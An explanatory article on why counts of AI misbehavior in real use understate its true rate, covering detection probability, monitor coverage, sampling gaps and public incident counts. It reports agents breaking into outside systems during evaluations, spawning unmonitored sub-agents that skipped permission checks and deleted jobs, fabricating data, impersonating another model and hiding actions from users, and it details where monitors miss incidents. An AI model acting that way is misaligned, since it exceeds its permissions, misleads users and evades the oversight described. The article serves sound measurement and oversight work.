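# Undetected and unreported incidents in field estimates of AI misbehavior

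## Why a count of observed AI misbehavior understates how often it happens

Counts of AI misbehavior in real use depend on people noticing and reporting it. Companies find some cases in their own logs, customers complain about others, and a few reach the newspapers. Cases that went unnoticed or unreported are missing, so the count is usually lower than the true number. Epidemiologists have the same problem with infectious disease, because people with mild cases often never see a doctor, and they have developed ways to correct for it. Much of the recent evidence on AI concerns agents, which are models that use software tools to edit files, run commands and send messages, often with nobody watching.

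### Incidents, exposure and rates

An *incident* is one occasion on which an AI system acted against the intentions or rules of its user, operator or developer. Counting incidents requires a stricter definition, and people choose different ones. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus definition as of July 2025 and settled on events that caused harm or could have. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against the user's intention. A fraud that an AI system carries out exactly as its user asked fits Wei and Heim's definition but falls outside METR's catalogue. Defining incidents by behavior visible in the log also helps. The coding rules in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing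 of AI Systems* (2026) call for descriptions like "modified the wrong file" rather than "failed to understand the task", and they do not fault an agent for a missing permission that it ran into and reported.

*Exposure* is the amount of use in which an incident could have happened, for instance the number of agent sessions. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs in which a model might have had live Internet access. As *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) reports, the company found three incidents across six runs, in which models got into the systems of three organisations without permission. That makes 0.21 incidents per 10,000 runs, or 0.43 affected runs per 10,000. Both figures are correct and one is twice the other, so a rate means little until its unit is clear. (These were tests, but the arithmetic is the same for real use.)

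The *field count* is the number of distinct confirmed incidents known from real use, and the *field rate* is the number of incidents per unit of exposure in real use. A *naive* field rate is the field count divided by the exposure, with no allowance for undetected or unreported incidents. The *laboratory rate* is the share of evaluation runs in which a model misbehaves.

People compare the laboratory rate with the field rate because developers want a number before release, when there is no real use to count. The laboratory rate serves as a forecast, which the field rate later checks. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) made this comparison at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader checked those replies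 for misbehavior, and after release the same grader checked real traffic. Across 60 pairs of a misbehavior type and a model release, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rate in production. A laboratory rate can be too high, but it can also be far too low. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the measured rate after release was 35.2.

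More traditional tests resemble real use less. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to classify transcripts, it recognised at least 98.9% of those from each traditional type of evaluation as tests, and mistook 5.38% of real conversations for tests. A model that can recognise a test may behave differently in one. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) argue more broadly that experiments do not establish how prevalent a behavior is outside them.

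In an evaluation, a grader normally checks every run, but in real use people examine only a fraction of what happened. A naive field rate counts the rest as clean, so it isn't directly comparable to an evaluation rate. OpenAI's team avoided part of this problem by using the same grader for evaluations and real use, but both rates leave out any misbehavior that grader misses, so they can agree and still both be too low.

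### From the event to the count

Take a coding agent whose user has told it to leave a database alone. It deletes a table anyway and reports that the job went well. Before that event can appear in a public tally it has to get past several points where incidents drop out. One of them is the *monitor*, an automated system, usually another AI model, that reads records of an AI system's actions and flags suspicious ones for people to review. Suppose 100 such incidents happen, with these made-up chances:

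| What has to happen | Chance, given the steps above it | Incidents left out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The company's software logs the action | 0.80 | 80 |
| A monitor flags the log | 0.50 | 40 |
| A reviewer recognises the incident | 0.75 | 30 |
| The company enters it in its incident records | 0.80 | 24 |
| The company discloses it | 0.50 | 12 |

The five chances multiply to 0.12. This is the *detection probability*, p, for an outsider who works from the company's disclosures. In general, p is the chance that an incident ends up in the count being used, so it depends on the count. For an employee who works from the company's own incident records, p is 0.24. Although none of the five steps looks bad on its own, together they leave about seven in eight incidents out of the outsider's count.

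Epidemiologists have done this multiplication for years. *The burden of legionnaires' disease in Belgium, 2013 to 2017* describes surveillance as a pyramid, with every sick person at the base and the reported cases at the tip. For a case to reach the tip, the patient has to seek care, a doctor has to diagnose the disease correctly, and somebody has to report it. If a case passes from one level to the next with probability x, the analyst multiplies by 1/x to estimate the number of cases at the level below. The factors in the table are 1.25, 2, 1.33, 1.25 and 2, which multiply to about 8.3, and 8.3 times 12 gives back the 100. *Disease Burden of 32 Infectious Diseases in the Netherlands, 2007-2011* divides missed cases into two types. Under-ascertainment covers patients who never contact a health service, and under-reporting covers those who do but whose case a doctor misclassifies or fails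 to report. The nearest equivalents for AI are incidents that no reviewer sees, and incidents that a reviewer sees but misjudges or that the company does not disclose.

Each chance in the middle column of the table applies only to incidents that survived the earlier steps, and those may not be representative of all incidents. Suppose half of the 80 logged incidents are blatant and half subtle, and the monitor flags 90% of the blatant ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Reviewers then receive 36 blatant incidents and 4 subtle ones. If they recognise 80% of blatant incidents and 30% of subtle ones, they confirm 30 of those 40, which is the 0.75 in the table. A company that tested its reviewers on an even mixture would measure 0.55 instead, and would get the wrong p by using that figure. The count would also misrepresent the kinds of misbehavior, because only about one of the 30 confirmed incidents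 would be subtle, compared with half of those in the logs.

Detection also depends on where people look. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) collected 22 documented incidents, of which 12 came from evaluations, six from internal tests, and only one from deployment. The other three began in training or evaluation setups from which the agent reached public services. The low count from deployment is weak evidence that agents behave well once customers have them, because evaluators look for misbehavior and customers who want a bug fixed mostly don't.

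Some fields have a high p. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. With p = 0.91, correcting for missing incidents raises the count by only about ten percent. Most of those reports come from one central system, but at least ten others contribute. AI incidents can also be counted through more than one route. For example, a user may complain about a session that the monitor did not flag. Each extra route raises p for the combined count.

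### One equation with two unknowns

Statisticians describe the situation with two layers of chance. Suppose an AI system produces r incidents per session on average and people run E sessions. The number of incidents then varies around r × E, and if incidents are rare and independent of each other it follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of such events. Each incident survives into the count with probability p. The surviving incidents are a random subset of the original ones (the process is "thinned"), and their number follows a Poisson distribution too, with a smaller average:

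expected count = r × E × p

*Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (Brennan, Bannick and colleagues, 2021) sets out the model for health statistics, and *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) uses the same two layers. With the p of 0.12 from the table and a true rate of 2 incidents per 10,000 sessions, 200,000 sessions produce an average of 40 incidents, of which 4.8 are counted.

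A count of observed incidents can't establish the true rate unless we know what share of incidents were found. An expected count of 4.8 in 200,000 sessions fits a true rate of 0.24 per 10,000 if every incident is found, but it also fits a rate of 24 per 10,000 if only one in a hundred is found. The count has the same probability distribution in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. More data wouldn't help, because ten times as many sessions would raise the expected count to 48 under either explanation. Brennan and colleagues note that perfect reporting is always among the valid solutions, which is perhaps why people assume it without noticing.

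How often incidents happen and how often people report them can be hard to separate, even with data on a variable that affects each. Brennan and colleagues simulated a favorable case, with one such variable for each and a model of the correct form. They repeated the simulation 5,000 times, using 50 data points each time. However strong they made the effect on reporting, its 95% interval included zero, so an analyst could not tell whether the variable made reporting more or less likely. Their remedy is to add outside knowledge about one of the factors.

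The same ambiguity affects trends. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) note that raw counts mix the propensity to report (p), the scale of use (E) and the frequency of harm per use (r). Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected transcripts that users had posted on X and found 65 incidents of scheming or related behavior in the first month of their study and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold rise. Posts discussing such behavior rose only 1.7-fold, which is decent evidence that people hadn't merely started talking about it more, but doesn't measure how much the use of agents grew. If use grows fast enough, the rate of harm can fall even as the count rises. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that bad responses in US chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm rose 1.7-fold between 2024 and 2025, while the conversations themselves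 roughly tripled, so the rate per conversation fell.

The count alone cannot be used to estimate p, but repeated reports of the same event may help. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) uses the first report from residents to establish that an incident exists and the later ones to estimate how fast people report. This method works if reports arrive by a steady random process. For public AI incidents, however, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Agent Incident Registry* that duplicate reports cannot show how many events went undisclosed, because the channels they searched overlap and were not sampled at random.

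### When the count is a lower bound

Mengesha and colleagues call the incidents in public databases a "hard lower bound", since the true harm cannot be smaller than the harm already recorded. This is correct for the number of incidents if each one in the count is real, is counted only once, and comes from the use being studied.

Duplicate reports are the most common reason a count might not be a lower bound. Shaffer Shane and colleagues reduced 895 credible reports to 698 incidents by merging those that described the same event, and Kumar and colleagues reduced 602 candidates to 487 records. In both cases, roughly one entry in five was a repeat. Merging can also introduce errors. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some duplicates and combined some separate incidents, so 698 could be slightly too high or too low.

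Even a low rate of false alarms can inflate a count of incidents, because incidents are rare and sessions are plentiful. If a monitor and its reviewers wrongly confirm one innocent session in 100,000, a million sessions yield about ten incidents that never happened. Including real events of the wrong kind also inflates the count. Of the 487 records in Kumar and colleagues' registry, 285 are vulnerability disclosures or research demonstrations, and only five of those involved realized harm. Kumar and colleagues disclose this, but it means that 487 is not a minimum for agent failures in the field.

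The self-harm study by Mengesha and colleagues shows that a lower bound based on recorded incidents can be unreliable, and that even a reliable one can be far below the total. For 2025, the team found 12 matching entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn largely from news reports, and their software estimated that these represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Nearly all of those cases came from two composite entries, one of them an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. A user showing such signs is not in itself an incident of a chatbot failing that user, so this "hard" bound is unreliable. A similar database run by the OECD gave 77 matches, but removing duplicates and composites left three individual cases with four harms, which is a sound minimum. The team's own estimate from usage figures was about 4 million conversations in which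 a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. That estimate applies OpenAI's figures to every chatbot, and most of the conversations presumably did not involve physical harm, as the recorded cases did. Even so, the minimum provides almost no information about the total.

A sound count can also overstate the underlying rate r, because the number of incidents varies by chance. When the expected number of incidents, r × E, is 5, nine or more will occur about 7% of the time. If nine occur and investigators find them all, the naive field rate is nearly twice the true rate, even though nobody made a mistake. Chance matters less for large counts, unless incidents cluster, as when one faulty instruction causes the same misbehavior in dozens of sessions.

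### 300 expected, 42 found

Suppose a company's customers run 1,000,000 agent sessions. Before release, its evaluators saw the agent misbehave in 3 of every 10,000 test runs. The company applies the same definition of misbehavior to real use and counts at most one incident per session, so at the test rate, it would expect 300 incidents.

The monitor and its reviewers confirm 36 incidents, and user reports yield 14. Eight incidents are on both lists, so the field count is 36 + 14 − 8 = 42, and all 42 are real. The naive field rate is 0.42 per 10,000, about a seventh of the predicted rate.

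Chance does not explain a gap of that size. If the laboratory rate held in the field and the company found every incident, the expected count would be about 300, with a standard deviation of about 17, and 42 is about fifteen standard deviations lower. The naive rate is still slightly uncertain, because a count of 42 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an expected count between about 30 and 57. A cautious lower bound for the underlying field rate is therefore 0.30 per 10,000 rather than 0.42.

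The company's managers could decide that the evaluation overstated the problem, perhaps because the test tasks tempted the agent in ways that customers' work seldom does, and that the true field rate is close to 0.42 per 10,000. Its safety team could reply that the evaluation was right and that monitoring and user reports together caught 42 of 300 incidents, a detection probability of 0.14. The true rate could also be in between, such as 1 per 10,000 with 42% of incidents found. In the safety team's favor, the monitor certainly misses some incidents, because six that users reported were missing from its list. But the total of 42 doesn't show how many incidents both the monitor and the users missed.

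## Finding where monitoring and review lose incidents

In the example, users reported six incidents that are missing from the monitor's list. The company's engineers can look up those sessions and find the step at which each incident was lost. Suppose the company logged all six, but the monitor flagged only one, and a reviewer dismissed that one as a false alarm. Five of the six were then lost at flagging, so it is probably the first step to examine. But users noticed all six, and the incidents that nobody noticed may have been lost at other steps.

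A *loss table* extends this exercise to the whole process. It has one row for each step between an incident and the count, and it separates measurements from assumptions.

| Step | What the company can measure | What it assumes if it stops there | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | Share of sessions with a complete log | Unlogged sessions go wrong no more often than logged ones | Finance staff, from billing records |
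| Flagging | Share of logged sessions that the monitor reads, and share that it flags | The monitor catches nearly every incident in what it reads | Staff who examine unflagged sessions, or outsiders who test the monitor |
| Human review | Share of flags that a person opens | Flags that nobody opened were false alarms | Anyone with access to the review queue |
| Recognition | How often two reviewers agree about a record | Dismissed flags were false alarms | A second reviewer who doesn't know the first verdict |
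| Recording | Share of confirmed cases with an entry in the incident records | Cases that other teams handled were something else | An auditor who compares the teams' records |

An outsider also needs a row for disclosure. Filling in the second column is mostly counting, and estimates go wrong in the third. Leaving a step out of the table has the same effect as giving it a chance of 1, so a step that nobody has measured needs a row marked "unknown". The last column matters because a monitoring team tends to rely on its own logs, which can't show what never reached them. Billing records can reveal sessions missing from the logs, because the company charges for a session whether or not it logged what the agent did.

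### How much of the traffic a monitor reads

In March 2026 OpenAI said it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic for misalignment, meaning behavior that departs from what the developer or user intended. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's most powerful models at the time. It had access to everything the coding agent had seen and done, including its written reasoning, and the system passed more serious cases to people within 30 minutes.

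The other 0.1% wasn't a random sample, because it came mainly from bespoke or local setups. Employees who run an agent through home-made software may be doing unusual work, or may have found that the standard tools got in the way, so their sessions could easily go wrong more often than the rest. If they went wrong ten times as often, they would contain about 1% of all incidents. At a hundred times as often, they would contain about 9%, and at a thousand times, about half. The missing sessions could therefore include a kind of incident that happens only in such setups, but leaving them out probably wouldn't change the overall rate for coding traffic very much.

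The bigger problem is that the 99.9% covers only coding traffic. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says that its monitoring of models' reasoning had focused on internal coding rather than research workloads. An analyst who applied the 99.9% to all of OpenAI's internal use would have badly overstated coverage. A coverage figure has to be measured on the same exposure that is used to calculate the incident rate.

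High coverage doesn't guarantee a high detection probability, because a monitor can process a record of an incident without flagging it. OpenAI reported that its monitor had flagged everything employees had escalated on their own, along with other cases. That is encouraging, but employees only escalate what they notice, so the result is weak evidence that the monitor catches the incidents they miss.

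Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes a different arrangement, in which monitors read samples of much of the internal traffic. This monitoring is "offline", meaning that it examines records after the event and cannot block an action. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the sampling rates, and the security blog rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), sets them out in a table much like this one:

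| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from the most common agent software | Output only | All |
| Output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Tool calls that might have an impact, from the most common coding agents | Input and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Input and output | 0.2% |
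| All other traffic | Input and output | 0.02%, not consistently |

The monitor that reads both input and output also examines whatever the output-only monitor flags. According to rud.is, about half of all text from agent software reaches it at some point.

Random sampling misses many incidents, but at a known rate. If a monitor reads a random 0.2% of sessions and reviewers confirm one incident, that incident represents about 500. An estimate based on a single case is very uncertain, but the sampling itself doesn't bias it. If the system samples individual requests at the same rate instead of whole sessions, the monitor has about an 18% chance of reading at least one request from an incident spread over 100, and that request may look innocent by itself.

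Exclusions are a bigger problem than sampling, because scaling up a count can't recover incidents from traffic that had no chance of being selected. Anthropic's monitors covered "most internal users" but left out some non-coding use, most of which the company still logged. One employee whose use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped permission checks and also ran without monitoring, and one of them deleted many jobs. As rud.is points out, staff discovered the incident because of the deletion. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. If the agent had done something less conspicuous, the incident would probably never have been counted.

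At Anthropic, a second stage filters the monitors' flags and passes the most worrying cases to researchers, who review about 50 trajectories (records of an agent's steps through a task) a week. thezvi reports that this stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185 but in two cases also removed most of the true alarms. The company needs some such filter because reviewers could not read 185 times as many false alarms, but the loss table still needs separate rows for the filter and for the reviewers' limited time. If researchers confirm at most one incident per trajectory, the count can't go much above 50 a week, and near that ceiling it would stay flat while the true number rose.

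Outsiders can check some of this. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the pipeline and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. But outside accounts can also put an incident in the wrong row. rud.is places the cybersecurity incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating in the traffic that the company sampled at 0.2%, whereas Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's work on monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they happened, but mostly ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. An analyst who doesn't know the size of that sample can't scale the incidents up, and shouldn't multiply them by 500 as the 0.2% rate would imply.

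Anthropic has since extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents powered by its most advanced models. Its count of incidents may well rise as a result, even if its models behave no worse. Analysts should calculate separate rates for the periods before and after the change.

### A zero from a system that was not recording

Anthropic also has outside workers converse with its models and rate their answers. It normally runs classifier programs to detect and block requests for help with biological weapons, but these did not run on the human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people produced some 133 million exchanges there in that time. The classifiers are meant to detect dangerous users rather than misbehaving models, but a monitor for agents could also be missing from some platforms.

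The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that a setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the recording of flags. A search of the records for flagged conversations on these platforms would have found none, just as it would have after eleven months of harmless use. Anthropic's previous Risk Report, in February 2026, had not considered the platforms as a source of risk. The company has since revised its verdict for that date from "very low" to "low".

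Anthropic could investigate because it still had the transcripts. It used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to check every message people sent in the affected period, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the other 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations with possible dual uses and no clearly concerning misuse.

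That result is much better evidence than the original zero, because someone had looked for incidents. It still depends on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 recognised, and on an assumption about the 348 red-teaming transcripts that staff did not read. Anthropic says that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a red-teaming job with one of its vendors. That person's requests would have been among the transcripts that staff only sampled. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that this gap raised real-world risk, partly because the conversations were mostly short.

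A company can guard against this error by recording how much the monitor examined next to how much it flagged. Zero flags from 133 million examined exchanges would be a finding, whereas zero flags from zero examined exchanges is missing data. The zero was also suspicious in itself. Red-teamers on these platforms were writing dangerous requests on purpose, so a working system should have flagged some of them. (Planting known failures in the traffic applies the same idea deliberately.)

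The gap also shows why a single average for logging isn't enough. A company that logs 98% of its sessions could be losing 2% at random everywhere, or everything from one platform for several months, and only the random loss is easy to correct. The logging row therefore needs a separate entry for each platform and period. Anthropic says that finding this gap makes other, similar gaps more likely, so a careful analyst would not enter 1 for platforms with no known gap.

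### Warnings that people saw and did not recognise

OpenAI's staff saw signs of the behavior behind the Hugging Face break-in about eight weeks before they understood what was happening. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents through a shared software service, as well as cases of Internet access that broke the rules. On 27 June, a security tool alerted staff to unusual network activity. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and found the agents' improvised message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

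The service went down late on 4 July. After an alert the next day, responders found that somebody had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says that at that point the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know of the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

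Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. Another internal alert on 19 July at first seemed unrelated. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation, so the two companies had been investigating the same event.

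OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It explains that new kinds of agent behavior don't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising them can take expertise from several teams. The setting probably made this harder, because staff expect to see hacking in a test of hacking ability and can easily explain away an alert from one. The crashed service also gave responders a more familiar problem, which they fixed.

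Logging and flagging worked at least partly here, but the incident was lost at recognition. Recording may also have been flawed. Responders opened a security incident on 5 July, so OpenAI's records contained an entry before the break-in. If they filed it as a compromised service, a count of AI agents' misbehavior made on 10 July would have missed it.

OpenAI says that the monitoring it now uses would have caught the initial activity and paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. That claim is about whether monitoring would flag the activity, and OpenAI made it already knowing what to look for. Staff had received alerts on 27 June and 5 July, and another alert might have met the same response. Another of OpenAI's changes bears more directly on whether staff recognize an incident. Teams that receive a page are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within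 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

Anthropic found that it had missed problems at the same step. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its monitors' flags on training environments (the tasks on which a model practises) as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use for longer. These were faulty tasks rather than incidents, but a company that assumes every dismissed flag was a false positive would miss incidents in the same way. It can estimate how many it misses by giving a second reviewer some of the dismissed flags, mixed with flags that the first reviewer upheld.

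Late recognition also makes recent months appear to have had fewer incidents than they did. According to a letter to Anthropic from US Rep. Casar's office, the first of the company's unauthorised intrusions happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began the search that found it. A count taken on 1 July would have shown none for April. Every count therefore needs the date it was taken, and an apparent improvement in the latest months may disappear once reviewers find incidents they had missed.

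### When the same incidents are hard at every step

Once each row has a number, the company can multiply the numbers to get p, provided that it measured each step on the incidents that reached that step. Using other test material can make the estimate of p badly wrong, because an incident that is hard to catch at one step is often hard to catch at the next. For example, an agent in a home-made setup may not leave a complete log, and even if it does, its commands may be unfamiliar to both the monitor and the reviewer.

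Suppose 200 incidents happen, 100 of them easy to catch and 100 hard. At each of three steps, an easy incident has a 0.9 chance of getting through to the next and a hard one has a 0.3 chance. On average, this is what happens:

| | Easy | Hard | Total | Share that passed this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happened | 100 | 100 | 200 | |
| Logged | 90 | 30 | 120 | 0.60 |
| Flagged | 81 | 9 | 90 | 0.75 |
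| Recognised | 72.9 | 2.7 | 75.6 | 0.84 |

The shares in the last column multiply to 0.378, which is the true p, and 75.6 divided by 0.378 gives back the 200.

Suppose the company tests each step separately, on an even mixture of easy and hard incidents. Every step scores 0.6, the average of 0.9 and 0.3. The product of the three scores is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, and dividing 75.6 by 0.216 gives an estimated total of 350. This estimate is too high because it assumes that half of the incidents reaching each step are hard, when most of the hard ones drop out at the first step. Multiplying the scores within each class and then averaging the two results gives the correct p, (0.9³ + 0.3³) / 2 = 0.378.

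The opposite error is probably more common, because the incidents a company can test with are usually the ones it caught. In the example, 96% of the caught incidents are easy. Each step would score about 0.88 on that mixture, the product of the scores would be 0.68, and the estimated total would be 111. The same 75.6 confirmed incidents can give an estimate of 111 or 350, depending on the test material, when the true number is 200.

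The last column can also mislead managers about where to spend money. The three steps are equally good, and reviewers have the highest figure, 0.84, only because they receive the easiest mixture of incidents. Making any one step perfect would raise the count to only 90, because the other two steps would still lose 91 of the 100 hard incidents.

One remedy is a separate loss table for each class of incident. For the hard incidents, p is 0.3³ = 0.027, and dividing the expected 2.7 confirmed cases by 0.027 correctly gives 100. In practice the company would have a whole number of confirmed cases, and its estimate would be 74 with two cases and 148 with four. It would also need to know the 0.3 rate for each step, which is difficult to measure because very few of the incidents it has already caught are hard ones.

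If the chance at any step is zero, as it was for recording flags on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms, p is zero and the company can't divide by it. The company then has to go back and examine that traffic, or exclude it from the exposure and report a rate only for the rest.

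## Allowing for people and companies that do not report

The loss table covers what happens inside a company, but many incidents come to light only if somebody else reports them. This can fail in four ways. Users may not notice that anything went wrong, or may notice and tell nobody. If an agent harms someone other than its user, that person or organisation may never find out. A company may also know about an incident and not publish it. An analyst needs to tell these apart because they have different remedies. For instance, an easier way to report problems only helps with users who have already noticed one.

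### Users who notice nothing and users who tell nobody

In the invented example, the monitor and its reviewers confirmed 36 incidents, and users reported only eight. The company's lists don't show why users didn't report the other 28, but the company could ask them. A simpler reporting form would probably raise the count if most of these users saw the problem and fixed it themselves. If most never noticed it, the form won't help, and the company has to find such incidents in its logs.

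Misbehavior is easy to miss when the result looks right. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes a model that used a Python program to answer a question about the sizes of lakes. The user wanted a source, so the model uploaded a file to the Internet and cited it, without telling the user. Another model could not find the earnings figures it needed, so it made some up and presented them as data from the requested source. In both cases, a user who didn't check the source would have had no reason to complain.

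Public reports therefore overrepresent incidents that users can uncover by asking. In several cases that Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected from X, the AI system admitted what it had done after the user challenged it. One agent failed to start Claude Opus as its user had requested, and answered as if it were Opus for seven hours before telling the user. If it had never told the user, the user might have had nothing to post.

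Users who don't report a problem may still show that they are annoyed. OpenAI uses AI models to search past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allow it, for places where the user's tone gets worse. The models then judge whether ChatGPT caused the change. Such conversations are roughly twice as likely to show ChatGPT breaking the company's rules for its models. This helps reviewers choose where to look, but it would miss most misbehavior. If the tone worsens in one conversation in ten, those conversations contain only about a fifth of the misbehavior, even at twice the usual rate.

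Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that confidentiality can stop professional developers from sharing transcripts, and that less technical users may not realise an incident is worth reporting. Most of the cases the team recorded in 2026 came from software developers using AI at work, according to Eastern Eye (2026). This could be because coding agents misbehave more than other systems, or because developers use agents more or post more about them.

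### Outsiders who never find out

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives direct evidence about victims. Anthropic contacted the three organisations that its models had broken into on 27 July 2026. The two that it could reach had not detected the intrusions. (A later passage in the same post says that none of the three had, but Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.)

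The models used basic techniques in these intrusions, such as exploiting weak passwords. In the most serious case, they took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data.

Both victims failed to notice, but two is a small sample. If only 22% of such victims failed to notice, there would be about a 5% chance that both of these did. The evidence suggests that victims often miss intrusions, but it doesn't show that they nearly always do. Hugging Face detected its own break-in and announced it before OpenAI had made the connection.

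Outsiders who notice an attack may also not know that an AI system carried it out. In one of the Anthropic incidents, a model published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems automatically removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. Until Anthropic told the PyPI team where the package came from, the team presumably had no reason to treat it differently from malware written by a person.

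The developer is better placed to find incidents that victims do not report, because its transcripts show what the agent did to other people's systems. It can search the transcripts for incidents and ask each victim what they already knew about theirs. The share of victims who already knew is an estimate of the share of incidents that a count based on victims' complaints could have included.

### What a count of public posts can estimate

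*Scheming in the wild*, the study by Shaffer Shane and colleagues, is the most detailed attempt to count incidents from what users post. The team works at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation. It searched X for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or a strong reaction, and included either an image or a link to a shared chat. It then filtered the posts in stages:

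| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed a first screening by a cheap AI model | 183,420 |
| Posts that Claude Opus 4.6 scored at least 5 out of 9 for evidence of scheming or related behavior | 895 |
| Distinct incidents after merging repeated reports | 698 |

The 183,420 "transcripts" in the paper's abstract are posts that a model selected as possibly relevant, under instructions to keep any borderline case. Dividing 698 by 183,420 gives about 0.4%, which is roughly the share of selected posts that were counted as incidents, not the share of AI sessions that go wrong.

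The scoring was deliberately strict. The model had instructions to score a post 0 if it lacked a transcript or screenshot, and to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. To test the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. Their agreement with each other was 0.70, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and the model's agreement with their consensus was 0.77. That is good agreement for such a subjective task, but the test did not cover genuine incidents that the first screening discarded.

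The total depends heavily on the cut-off. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a cut-off of 6 would have left 182. A model that scored incidents slightly lower or higher could also have changed the total a great deal.

A famous incident is also much more likely to be counted than an obscure one. One event, in which an agent deleted a user's emails, accounted for 112 of the 895 posts. The search could have missed most of those posts and still found the event, but it found many other incidents through only one post.

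Merging the posts introduced some smaller errors. In a manual check, the team split a group of five posts about the coding service Replit into five incidents. But by the paper's description, one of those posts was a later report of a database deletion already in the group, and another was a follow-up about an erased codebase.

In the study's best-known result, monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, while posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold. A second control, posts that combined AI with a negative reaction, rose 1.3-fold. Dividing 4.9 by 1.7 leaves a rise of about 2.9-fold that general discussion of scheming doesn't explain.

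These controls don't measure how likely a user who sees misbehavior is to post a screenshot of it. After a famous case, that likelihood could rise faster than general discussion. Growth in the use of agents could also explain the rest, since several new agent products came out during those five months. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities.

The team still counts incidents, through what it now calls the Loss of Control Observatory. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) puts the Observatory's count for July 2026 at over 300, nearly double the June figure. June must therefore have had around 150 or 160 incidents, about half of the 319 in the month to 12 March. The July surge brought the count back to roughly its March level. Another 4.9-fold rise over the four months after March would have taken it past 1,500 by July.

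Agent use probably did not fall by half between March and June. Agents may have behaved better, users may have grown tired of posting about them, or the team may have changed its search or scoring. The monthly totals alone do not show which of these happened, and the same problem arises whenever detection changes over time.

A count of public posts is good evidence that a behavior happens outside laboratories. It also gives an approximate minimum number of incidents and can warn of a spike. It can't give a rate, because nobody knows how many sessions the people who post on X had, or what share of incidents they posted. It also can't rank models, because a model popular with people who post a lot would look worse. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that estimating how prone models are to scheme would require the number of interactions in which a model could have schemed but didn't.

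### Why incident databases don't give rates

Public databases have other selection biases. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor rely heavily on news reports, which favor novel events, human stories and serious harm. An agent that lies about saving a file rarely makes the news. The AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of the incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues found on X. The Agent Incident Registry instead reflects what security researchers choose to study and publish, because well over half of its records are vulnerability disclosures or research demonstrations.

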